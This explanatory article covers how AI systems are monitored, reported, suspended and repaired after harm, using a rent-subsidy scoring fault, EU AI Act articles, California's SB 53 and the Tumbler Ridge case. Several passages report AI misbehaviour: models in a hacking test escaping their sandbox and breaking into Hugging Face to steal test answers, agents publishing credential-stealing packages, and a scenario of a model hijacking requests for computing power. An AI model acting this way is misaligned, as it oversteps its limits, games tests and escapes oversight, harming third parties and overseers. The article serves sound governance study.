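# Monitoring, complaints, and suspending or modifying AI systems after harm

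## What it means to monitor, suspend or modify an AI system

An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Examples include chatbots and programs that rank job applicants or estimate who qualifies for a welfare payment. Some systems cause harm even though developers test them before release. Somebody then has to notice the harm, decide whether to restrict the system or switch it off, repair it, and put it back into use. Monitoring means collecting and reviewing data about a system while people are using it. The term in EU law is post-market monitoring. A correction is any restriction or change to a system in use, made because the system has caused or threatens to cause harm.

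### Why testing before release is not enough

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) explains why dangerous behaviour might appear only after release. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but much of its explanation applies more widely. Testers cannot try every use of a system that has thousands of uses. Some failures need conditions that a laboratory lacks, such as a connection to another company's software or an attacker using a new method. Other harms build slowly. If a system displaces workers in a critical industry, the resulting weakness may take years to show, and no test before launch would detect it.

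Systems also change after testing. Users connect them to new tools, and developers issue small updates without repeating the full assessment. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company leaves its tested model unchanged but raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. Hobbyists had already built programs that let the model work through long tasks on its own, but these programs used to hit the limit a few minutes into each hour. With the higher limit, they can run without a break. Startups sell them to the public, and a political faction uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

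### One fault, from complaint to repair

Suppose a city pays a rent subsidy to households that earn less than €1,450 a month. It buys a system from a software company thatScores applicants on how likely they are to qualify, based on their bank records. The city automatically refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. The old version of the system averaged wages over three months, so it was slow to reflect a recent job loss. In March the company issues an update that relies mostly on the latest calendar month. The company tests the update on February's records and finds nothing wrong.

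A cleaner who earns €300 every Friday applies in June. She makes €15,600 a year, or €1,300 a month, so she qualifies. But the system bases her monthly income on May, which had five Fridays, so it calculates €1,500 and the city refuses her. The company happened to test the system on records from February, which had only four Fridays. She would have passed on those records, so the test missed the fault.

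Her refusal letter mentions a low score and gives no reason. She complains and encloses her payslips. A caseworker redoes the calculation by hand and finds that she qualifies. The city knows of only one mistake, which could have been a typing error, so it has staff recheck 200 refusals from the same month. They find 31 wrong, and 29 of those applicants are paid weekly. The company reruns the 29 cases, reproduces the error and traces it to the March update.

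The city now suspends part of the system's use. It still accepts the system's approvals, but caseworkers decide every case whose score would have led to a refusal. Their review is the fallback, the process that takes over while a system is restricted. With this fallback, decisions that took two days now take five weeks, and some of the people waiting are eligible and short of rent.

Meanwhile the company could go back to the version from before March, probably the same afternoon. That would fix the problem for the cleaner, but it would fail people who have just lost their jobs. The company instead builds a new version that averages thirteen weeks of wages and checks separately for a recent job loss. It tests this version on the 200 rechecked files and on months with five paydays. The city then switches automatic refusals back on, with staff reviewing each one for the first two months.

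None of this gets the cleaner paid; the city also has to reopen the refusals it has issued since March, correct them and pay the arrears. A remedy is what a harmed person receives, whether a corrected decision, compensation, an apology or an end to the harm. An operator can repair a system without providing one.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

The software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which contains the law's definitions, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The caseworker who reads the scores is a user. Someone at home asking a chatbot for a recipe is also a user, but not a deployer. The cleaner is an affected person because the system assesses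 her, although she never uses it. Article 3 does not define affected persons, but mentions them in its definition of AI literacy.

| Actor | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (software company) | The model, its test results, and whatever logs the city shares | The model itself, and which version runs |
| Deployer (city) | Every application, score, decision and complaint, but seldom the inside of the model | The cut-off, the role of the score, and whether to use it at all |
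| User (caseworker) | One file and one score at a time | A single decision, if the city allows overrides |
| Affected person (cleaner) | Her own circumstances and a refusal letter | Nothing in the system; she can complain |

The cleaner has the least control, yet only she knows from the start that the answer is wrong, though she does not know why. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives this difficulty as a reason for the law. It says that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly, for example in an application for a public benefit.

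A longer supply chain divides the evidence among more companies. If the software company had built its product on another firm's general-purpose model, that firm might see text requests with no sign that they concerned rent. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that no single actor can see all the signs of harm. They argue that when the effects are spread thinly over many people, detection depends entirely on reports from those affected.

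A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it for every customer at once. But O'Brien and colleagues consider most such restrictions unenforceable once other people hold copies of the model, as they do when it is published openly.

### Suspension, withdrawal, recall, rollback and modification

A suspension is a temporary stop to all or some use of a system, like the city's stop on automatic refusals. Withdrawal and recall are terms from EU product law. A withdrawal only prevents further supply, so the company could no longer sell the scoring system to another city, but the first city could keep using its copy to refuse people. A recall covers systems that deployers already have, and means getting them back, taking them out of service or disabling them.

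A rollback returns a model, prompt or configuration to an earlier version. It is fast and the operator knows roughly what to expect, but it also brings back the earlier version's faults. Modification produces a version that nobody has used before, so it needs fresh testing. An operator can also restrict a system without stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, removing a feature and forbidding particular uses, with full shutdown as the most severe measure.

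EU law defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A design change can also determine whether the requirements apply at all. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the Act, so the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider with a faulty older system may therefore have a reason to make only minor fixes and avoid a significant redesign.

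### What counts as an incident

In ordinary use, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. Official definitions differ on how much harm an event must involve to count, and on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest of the three main definitions. Its definition, given in *Name it to tame it*, covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The harm must have happened, and an event that could plausibly lead to such harm is instead called a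 "hazard".

The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" covers similar harms but sets a higher threshold. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The Act sets no such threshold for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes reading the Act as requiring providers to report only breaches that interfere significantly with rights, and on a large scale. The Commission explained that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that called for no action.

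California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, works differently. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning roughly that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event;
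- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only deception can be reportable before anyone is hurt.

Refusing the cleaner the subsidy could well count as an incident for the OECD if she has a legal right to it. In the EU, once the Act's high-risk rules apply to the city's system, one refusal would not be reportable on the Commission's reading, but a few thousand might be, since the draft's examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The city learns how many people were affected only by rechecking its files, which it does only because she complained. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether one fault that harms many people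 is one incident or many. In California, the case falls outside SB 53 because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and because nobody died.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the safety classifiers, smaller models that block dangerous requests and outputs, and confined the models being tested to a sandbox without internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to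 OpenAI's own testing.

Arnold and Llerena think SB 53 arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so deception was the only remaining ground for a report. The models had got around their restrictions, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means, and it is harder still to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer would need an investigation to answer such questions, when the purpose of a report is to start one. Their objection seems right. The usual defence of a narrow definition, that it spares companies and officials needless paperwork, is weak here because an SB 53 report need contain little more than a date and a short description.

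It is less clear whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds only one of the Act's four harms plausible, serious harm to property, and "property" there seems to mean physical objects, so the text alone created no duty to report. The Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, and OpenAI did report the break-in to the Commission's AI Office. It did not report that in May its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty was part of the reason. The Hugging Face break-in was probably an incident under the OECD's definition, which covers any harm to property, but that definition does not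 require anyone to report incidents.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has since called the gap a mistake. State officials have also been asked, by executive order, to recommend a new definition. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under a different law, which covers unfair business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

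### Who should be responsible

Some people think developers should find and correct harm themselves, because they understand their systems best and hold most of the controls. Others want regulators to enforce duties to monitor, report and repair, much as they do for medical devices and other products that can injure people. Still others would give people like the cleaner enforceable rights to complain, get a reasoned answer and obtain a remedy.

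Much of the disagreement is about practical questions. Can operators detect harm before anyone complains? What can courts and regulators order a company to do? How much evidence should it take to suspend a system that also helps people? Can engineers restrict or repair a system without shutting it down?

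## The case for leaving detection and correction to developers

In the rent-subsidy example, only the software company could trace the wrong refusals to their cause. The city had the applicants' files but not the model, and a regulator would have started with neither. Developers usually hold the logs and know how the system works and what they changed last. If they host the system, they can also restrict it without waiting for an order.

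Some failures end before an outsider could learn of them. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. By comparison, Sidhu and colleagues note that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

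A developer can also restrict only the part of the system that is causing the problem. The narrower the restriction, the fewer people lose a service they rely on, so the developer can justify acting early, while the evidence is still weak.

The idea took its current form in 2023. That July, the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) found in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that these commitments left gaps in monitoring and incident response after release. Three of the same researchers had published *Deployment corrections* two weeks earlier, which proposed a way to fill those gaps. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where large organisations keep a team on duty around the clock to watch for and respond to intrusions.

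### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five kinds, which a developer can combine.

| Correction | Examples | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block known abusers, or admit only approved customers | Misuse by a few people, or by people the developer cannot identify |
| Limits on frequency | Cap requests per hour, or the number of apps built on the model | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation |
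| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, or stop customers from retraining the model | Specific dangerous outputs, such as malware |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes uses, or cut off web browsing and other tools | Settings where an error could injure someone |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | Faults that the developer cannot explain or contain |

In the scenario about the raised request limit, the company restores the old cap for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking. A shutdown would also have stopped the political faction's agents, but it would have cut off the emergency services.

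Narrow measures can fail. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get past a second company's filters faster than its engineers can repair them. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws its own model completely.

### What a developer has to arrange beforehand

The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Much of the work happens during preparation, because a company cannot negotiate contracts or decide who is in charge once an emergency has begun.

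To prepare, a developer first sets triggers, which are conditions that call for a particular response. For example, if there is evidence that somebody is using the model to design a new pathogen, the team holds an emergency meeting and restricts the model to safety-critical customers. Everyone else gets the previous generation until engineers fix the problem.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the system at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that begins hijacking customers' requests at 1 a.m. to get more computing power for one user's task. About 15% of requests get unrelated answers at first, and 30% do an hour later. An automatic trigger cuts off most customers once users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody is tampering with requests. While the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, the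 team's leader orders a full shutdown, as the response plan allows.

In this scenario, a company can easily set a trigger too high. Only about a tenth of the stray answers reach a person who could mark them, because the rest go straight into other software. Even if users mark every stray answer they see, when 3% of answers are marked, about 30% are wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues describe ways of sharing the power to stop a model, but they do not recommend who should hold it. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to pause production. Amazon lets customer-service agents withdraw a product from sale when buyers report defects.

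Many customers pay for a guaranteed level of service. Unless their contracts make an exception for emergencies, a developer that stops a dangerous model may be in breach, which gives it a reason to switch the model back on too soon. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to permit interruptions and to require a fallback wherever an outage could hurt people. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff, like the caseworkers who took over the city's refusals. They think a fallback is not enough for a few uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start.

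During monitoring, the team sorts real incidents from false alarms and adjusts its triggers accordingly. Execution consists of containment, which stops the harm from spreading, for instance by disabling an account, and remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user has already circulated a pathogen design, containment has failed, but remediation can still prevent a similar incident. Meanwhile, the developer alerts the authorities, any competitors whose models may share the fault, and its safety-critical customers.

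Before returning the model to service, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders. It also reviews what caused the incident and why earlier checks missed it. Customers may get refunds or service credits, but these would not help the cleaner, who is not a customer.

### What developers promise and what they do

A 2026 survey by Sidhu and colleagues covers the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. About half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Eight clearly offer payments to people who report flaws, and six have a channel for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly describe tools for tracking models or their outputs into other companies' products.

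The details vary a good deal:

- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** makes a named officer accountable for interim measures if tests show that a model's capabilities exceed a safety threshold. The company also reviews past activity for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards), and employees can report breaches of its commitments anonymously.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** ties monitoring to a model's measured capabilities. If a model could reason well enough to undermine human control, the company may add automatic monitoring of its written reasoning.
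- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** refers to a plan for monitoring and incident response, but gives no operational detail.
- **Meta's Frontier AI Framework** concentrates on assessing risks before release.

A response plan needs a named decision-maker. Anthropic's officer comes closest to that role, although that officer's duty depends on capability tests rather than on harm. The survey's summaries do not mention contracts that permit interruption or fallbacks for critical customers, but Sidhu and colleagues did not set out to look for them. They also caution that published frameworks do not show everything a company does internally.

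Evidence of what developers do in practice is less complete. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company investigated AI-written social media posts, traced them to a fake think tank, and banned the ChatGPT accounts promoting it. A few weeks later, Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. However, Hugging Face noticed the July break-in days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own tests. Companies choose which of their successes to publish, so these cases show that a developer can act, but not how often one sees harm and leaves the system alone.

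### Warn, ban or tell the police

Sometimes the danger comes from a user, and restricting the model for everyone else would achieve little. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what the company does when someone appears to be planning violence. Software flags the conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Banned users can appeal.

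The mildest response is to keep the conversation going. ChatGPT refuses to help with the violence, tries to calm the user and suggests a helpline or a trusted friend. This may be right for someone in distress, but it depends on the user taking the advice. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports intermediate steps that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

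A ban stops a person from using one account, but they can still open another or go to a competitor, and the developer can no longer see what they are planning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes leave an attacker connected so that they can learn the attacker's identity and goals.

A mistaken report to the police can be dangerous, even though the police can visit someone at home and a software company cannot. When OpenAI described an earlier version of its policy, Futurism asked how it would stop people from impersonating an enemy and typing threats so that armed police raid the enemy's home. Privacy is another reason to limit such reports. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI did not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

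Choosing a threshold for reporting users to the police is hard because attackers are so rare. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 accounts with violent but vague conversations, and one belongs to someone who will carry out an attack. If the company reports them all, the police investigate 999 people who would have hurt nobody. If it waits until a user names a target and a date, it will probably miss the attacker.

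### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned the user, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, the 18-year-old attacker killed eight people, left about 25 others injured and then killed herself.

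OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. MobileSyrup (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy. Some staff seem to have disagreed at the time. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, is not a neutral account, but it relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

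O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria for referrals. Users no longer have to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular checks on the thresholds its software uses, and better detection of banned users who come back. The attacker had opened a second account after her ban, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public.

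OpenAI's letter dates from February 2026, the month of the shooting, and describes changes made "over the past several months", so the company had probably relaxed at least some of its criteria before the attack. If it had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned, it might have reported this one in time. A company that changes its rules after a mistake should reopen the cases it decided under the old ones, as the city had to do with its refusals.

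OpenAI has published one figure for its referrals to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so nobody outside it can tell whether referrals have gone up. The total also doesn't show how many referrals the police found useful. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

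Tumbler Ridge is good evidence that a developer can be the first to see danger, because OpenAI had the conversations eight months before the attack. The case is much weaker evidence for leaving the decision about referral to developers, even though nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI chose its own threshold for referral, and O'Leary announced the new commitments two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. According to MobileSyrup, the government had threatened to regulate chatbots.

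Developers also have a conflict of interest, because a company that reports a user may be handing over evidence against its own product. Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers allegations in *Mother Jones*, which did not describe its sources, that ChatGPT helped the attacker get around its own safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) notes that OpenAI already faces several lawsuits over the shooting.

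### Why a company might not stop

Banning one user costs a developer almost nothing, whereas stopping a product can be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is a serious problem for their proposal. The company loses revenue during the outage, customers whose own products break may leave for good, and some may sue. Its competitors may keep selling models that are just as dangerous. Freely available models may catch up, in which case stopping only delays the harm. And a company that expects to correct problems later may be tempted to release a model before it is ready.

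Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had built on either by then. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of other products rely on.

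Suppose that suspending a model for a week would cost its developer $50 million: $20 million in refunds and lost sales, and $30 million from customers moving to competitors. Leaving it running would do $200 million of harm to other people, but the developer expects to bear only $10 million of that, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Suspension would clearly be better for society, but the developer would save $40 million by doing nothing.

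O'Brien and colleagues offer several answers. Fallbacks and a frank explanation should persuade some customers to stay. Refunds may help too, though they make suspending the system more expensive. Contracts that allow interruptions reduce the developer's risk of being sued, but as O'Brien and colleagues admit, they do not protect people who are hurt when a customer has no working fallback.

Companies could also coordinate, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. If every competitor suspended its model too, the developer would not lose the $30 million in business to them. But it would still lose $20 million by suspending its model and only $10 million by keeping it running. Competitors whose models do not have the fault would also have little reason to suspend theirs.

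Shipowners pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could do the same for the cost of withdrawing a model. If the club covered 90% of the $50 million loss from suspending the model, the developer would lose $5 million by suspending, less than the $10 million it would lose by carrying on. The club would need strict rules on membership and payouts, or careful companies would end up paying for the losses of careless ones.

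Governments could also make it more expensive to keep running a dangerous model by holding companies liable when they fail to withdraw it promptly. In the example, a developer that had to pay for all $200 million of harm would suspend the model even without insurance. O'Brien and colleagues raise this possibility, along with legal duties to prepare for incidents and penalties for companies that fail to do so. Their proposal puts developers in charge of corrections but does not assume that they will always make them voluntarily.

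## The case for product-safety duties set by law

When a lift or heart monitor is faulty, a regulator can demand the manufacturer's records, order a repair and take the product off the market if the company refuses. People who want similar rules for AI can accept that developers understand their systems best. But they object to letting the developer alone decide whether to suspend a system, because the developer loses money from a suspension, while other people bear most of the harm if the system keeps running.

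Consider the developer that would lose $50 million by suspending its model for a week and $10 million by leaving it running. Suppose its turnover is $5 billion and the law allows fines of up to 3% of that, or $150 million. If the developer is sure of getting the full fine, it suspends the model. If it puts the chance below about 27%, leaving the model running still costs less, because the expected fine is smaller than the $40 million it saves by not suspending. So fines work only if companies expect the authority to notice and act. A regulator can also order every company whose model has the same fault to suspend it at the same time, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to careless ones.

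An authority may also spot faults that no single company can. Suppose three firms sell benefit-scoring software and all license the same component for reading bank records. Each hears of a few wrong refusals and attributes them to typing errors. An authority that gets reports from all three can see that the errors involve weekly wages and the same component. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to report every serious incident to the European Commission immediately, so the pattern could emerge even if the firms work in different countries. But the Act does not require anyone to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, whereas AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

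### From the monitoring plan to a recall

The EU AI Act applies this approach to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Suppose the rent-subsidy software first goes on sale in 2028, when the high-risk duties will apply to it in full.

Before the first sale, the software company has to write a monitoring plan. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data, from deployers or other sources, throughout a system's lifetime and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Under a good plan for this system, the company might ask each city how often caseworkers overturn a refusal, broken down by how often applicants are paid. That could have exposed the fault within weeks of the March update. But Article 72 does not specify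 which groups to compare or how often, and a plan that tracked only average accuracy could easily miss a fault affecting people who are paid weekly.

Article 20 applies once the company has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements, even without proof or an order. The company must immediately repair, disable, withdraw or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell the cities that use it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

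Under Article 26, the city must itself monitor the system as the instructions for use describe and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the company and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. Thirty-one wrong refusals in 200 files would surely give it that reason.

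However, Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend the use of "that system" and does not mention partial suspensions. The city in the example stopped automatic refusals but kept automatic approvals, which were not harming anyone. Read literally, the Act would require the city to stop the approvals too, and thousands of eligible people would wait longer for their rent money. A court or regulator would probably accept the narrower suspension, but it would be better if the Act explicitly allowed it.

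If the fault has caused a serious incident, Article 73 requires the company to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the company has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than:

- 2 days after the company learns of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states;
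- 10 days after it learns of an incident in which someone died;
- 15 days after it learns of any other serious incident.

A company that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault.

The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report. Under Article 79, if it has sufficient reason to think a system is dangerous, it evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to repair, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

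Under Article 82, the authority can order a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it meets every requirement. This power matters in a case like the cleaner's, where the company tested its update, found nothing wrong and might be able to show that it had followed the rules.

This procedure is slow compared with software. If the company takes 15 days to report, the authority takes another seven to act, and its order allows 15 working days, the process takes about six weeks, not counting the evaluation. The Act therefore relies on the company and the city to respond first, and the authority's powers are mostly for cases in which they don't.

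### One urgent repair under two rules

A company that wants to repair a system quickly must also consider one rule that protects the evidence of what went wrong and another that requires a new check if the system has changed substantially.

Suppose the city phones the company on Monday about the wrong refusals. By Tuesday morning the company has reproduced the error and estimates that the update caused several thousand of them. This is probably a serious incident, and the company wants to remove the fault by that evening.

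Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If engineers overwrite the March version while they look for the error, an inspector may never be able to rerun the cleaner's application. The rule covers changes made during an investigation but does not clearly cover a simple repair. A repair can destroy the same evidence, so a prudent company would treat repairs the same way.

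The company has to notify the authorities, but it does not need their permission. On Tuesday it can send an incomplete report that describes the planned change, and save a copy of the March version with its settings, its logs and the 29 cases it reran. These two steps should take a few hours if the company routinely keeps old versions, and then it can start work. The city can stop automatic refusals at once, since that doesn't change anything inside the software.

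Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Going back to the version from before March probably would not be a substantial modification, because the company has already assessed that version, but it would bring back the old problem for people who have just lost their jobs. Switching to the version that averages thirteen weeks of wages probably would be. The company did not plan for that change in the original assessment, and it affects how accurately the system measures income, and the Act regulates accuracy.

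For a public-benefits system, the provider does the assessment itself by checking its documentation and quality procedures against the Act, which might take days or weeks. Some biometric systems and many medical devices need an assessment by an outside body, which could delay a repair much longer. An authority can allow a system into use before the assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. Late rent money probably wouldn't qualify.

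The March update may have been a substantial modification, since it replaced a three-month average with a single month. If so, the company should have reassessed the system then. The reassessment might not have helped, because the company would probably have tested the system on February's records again.

A provider can avoid much of the wait by planning ahead, because changes it foresaw in the original assessment do not count as substantial. If the company had stated that it might vary the averaging period between four and 26 weeks, and listed the tests each setting must pass, it could run those tests on Tuesday and release the new version once it passed. Without such a plan, its quickest lawful course is to notify the authority, save the evidence and either roll back or leave refusals to the caseworkers until it has assessed the new version. That order is sensible for safety, but it makes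 applicants wait five weeks for a decision.

The rule still applies if the city makes the repair itself, because under Article 25 a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Most of this has not yet taken effect, because the European Union postponed the Act's high-risk requirements through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. For uses such as recruitment and public benefits, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation says that technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected.

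The amendment kept the existing dates for monitoring (Article 72), incident reports (Article 73), complaints to an authority (Article 85) and explanations of individual decisions (Article 86). It postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the main duties of providers and deployers, including those in Articles 20 and 26. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, also notes that the deferral is limited to Chapter III. On paper, then, providers of high-risk systems have had to monitor them and report serious incidents since August 2026.

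In practice these duties probably apply to almost nobody yet. They bind providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is among the postponed articles. The Commission's deadline for publishing guidance on the monitoring plan supports this reading, since it is 2 September 2027 and it would be strange for guidance to be due a year after companies needed a plan. But the text is awkward enough that providers cannot be sure a court would agree.

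The exemption for older systems also covers later sales. Once a company has lawfully sold one copy of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. The software company could therefore sell its 2026 version to a new city in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The city would still have to comply by the 2030 deadline for public authorities, but a private employer could keep using an old recruitment system indefinitely.

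Several other changes affect monitoring and correction:

- **The monitoring plan.** The Commission no longer has to set a binding template. It will publish a voluntary one, which lets companies fit the plan to their own organisation but may make plans harder to compare.
- **The AI Office.** This part of the Commission now has sole charge of systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of such systems will report serious incidents to the Office, even where a national authority would otherwise receive them.
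- **Investigations.** The Office can demand access to a system, order a company to keep data, and inspect and seal business premises in the EU. If a company disobeys, it can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day.

One duty to correct did start early, on 2 December 2026, when the Act began to ban AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that the provider observes or that people report. A provider that tested its product carefully can therefore still break the ban by failing to correct misuse after release.

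### General-purpose models

The high-risk rules are a poor fit for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have thousands of uses. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, protect them against theft and attack, and reduce systemic risks. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must also track serious incidents and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no fixed deadline, but a voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity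 breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other incidents.

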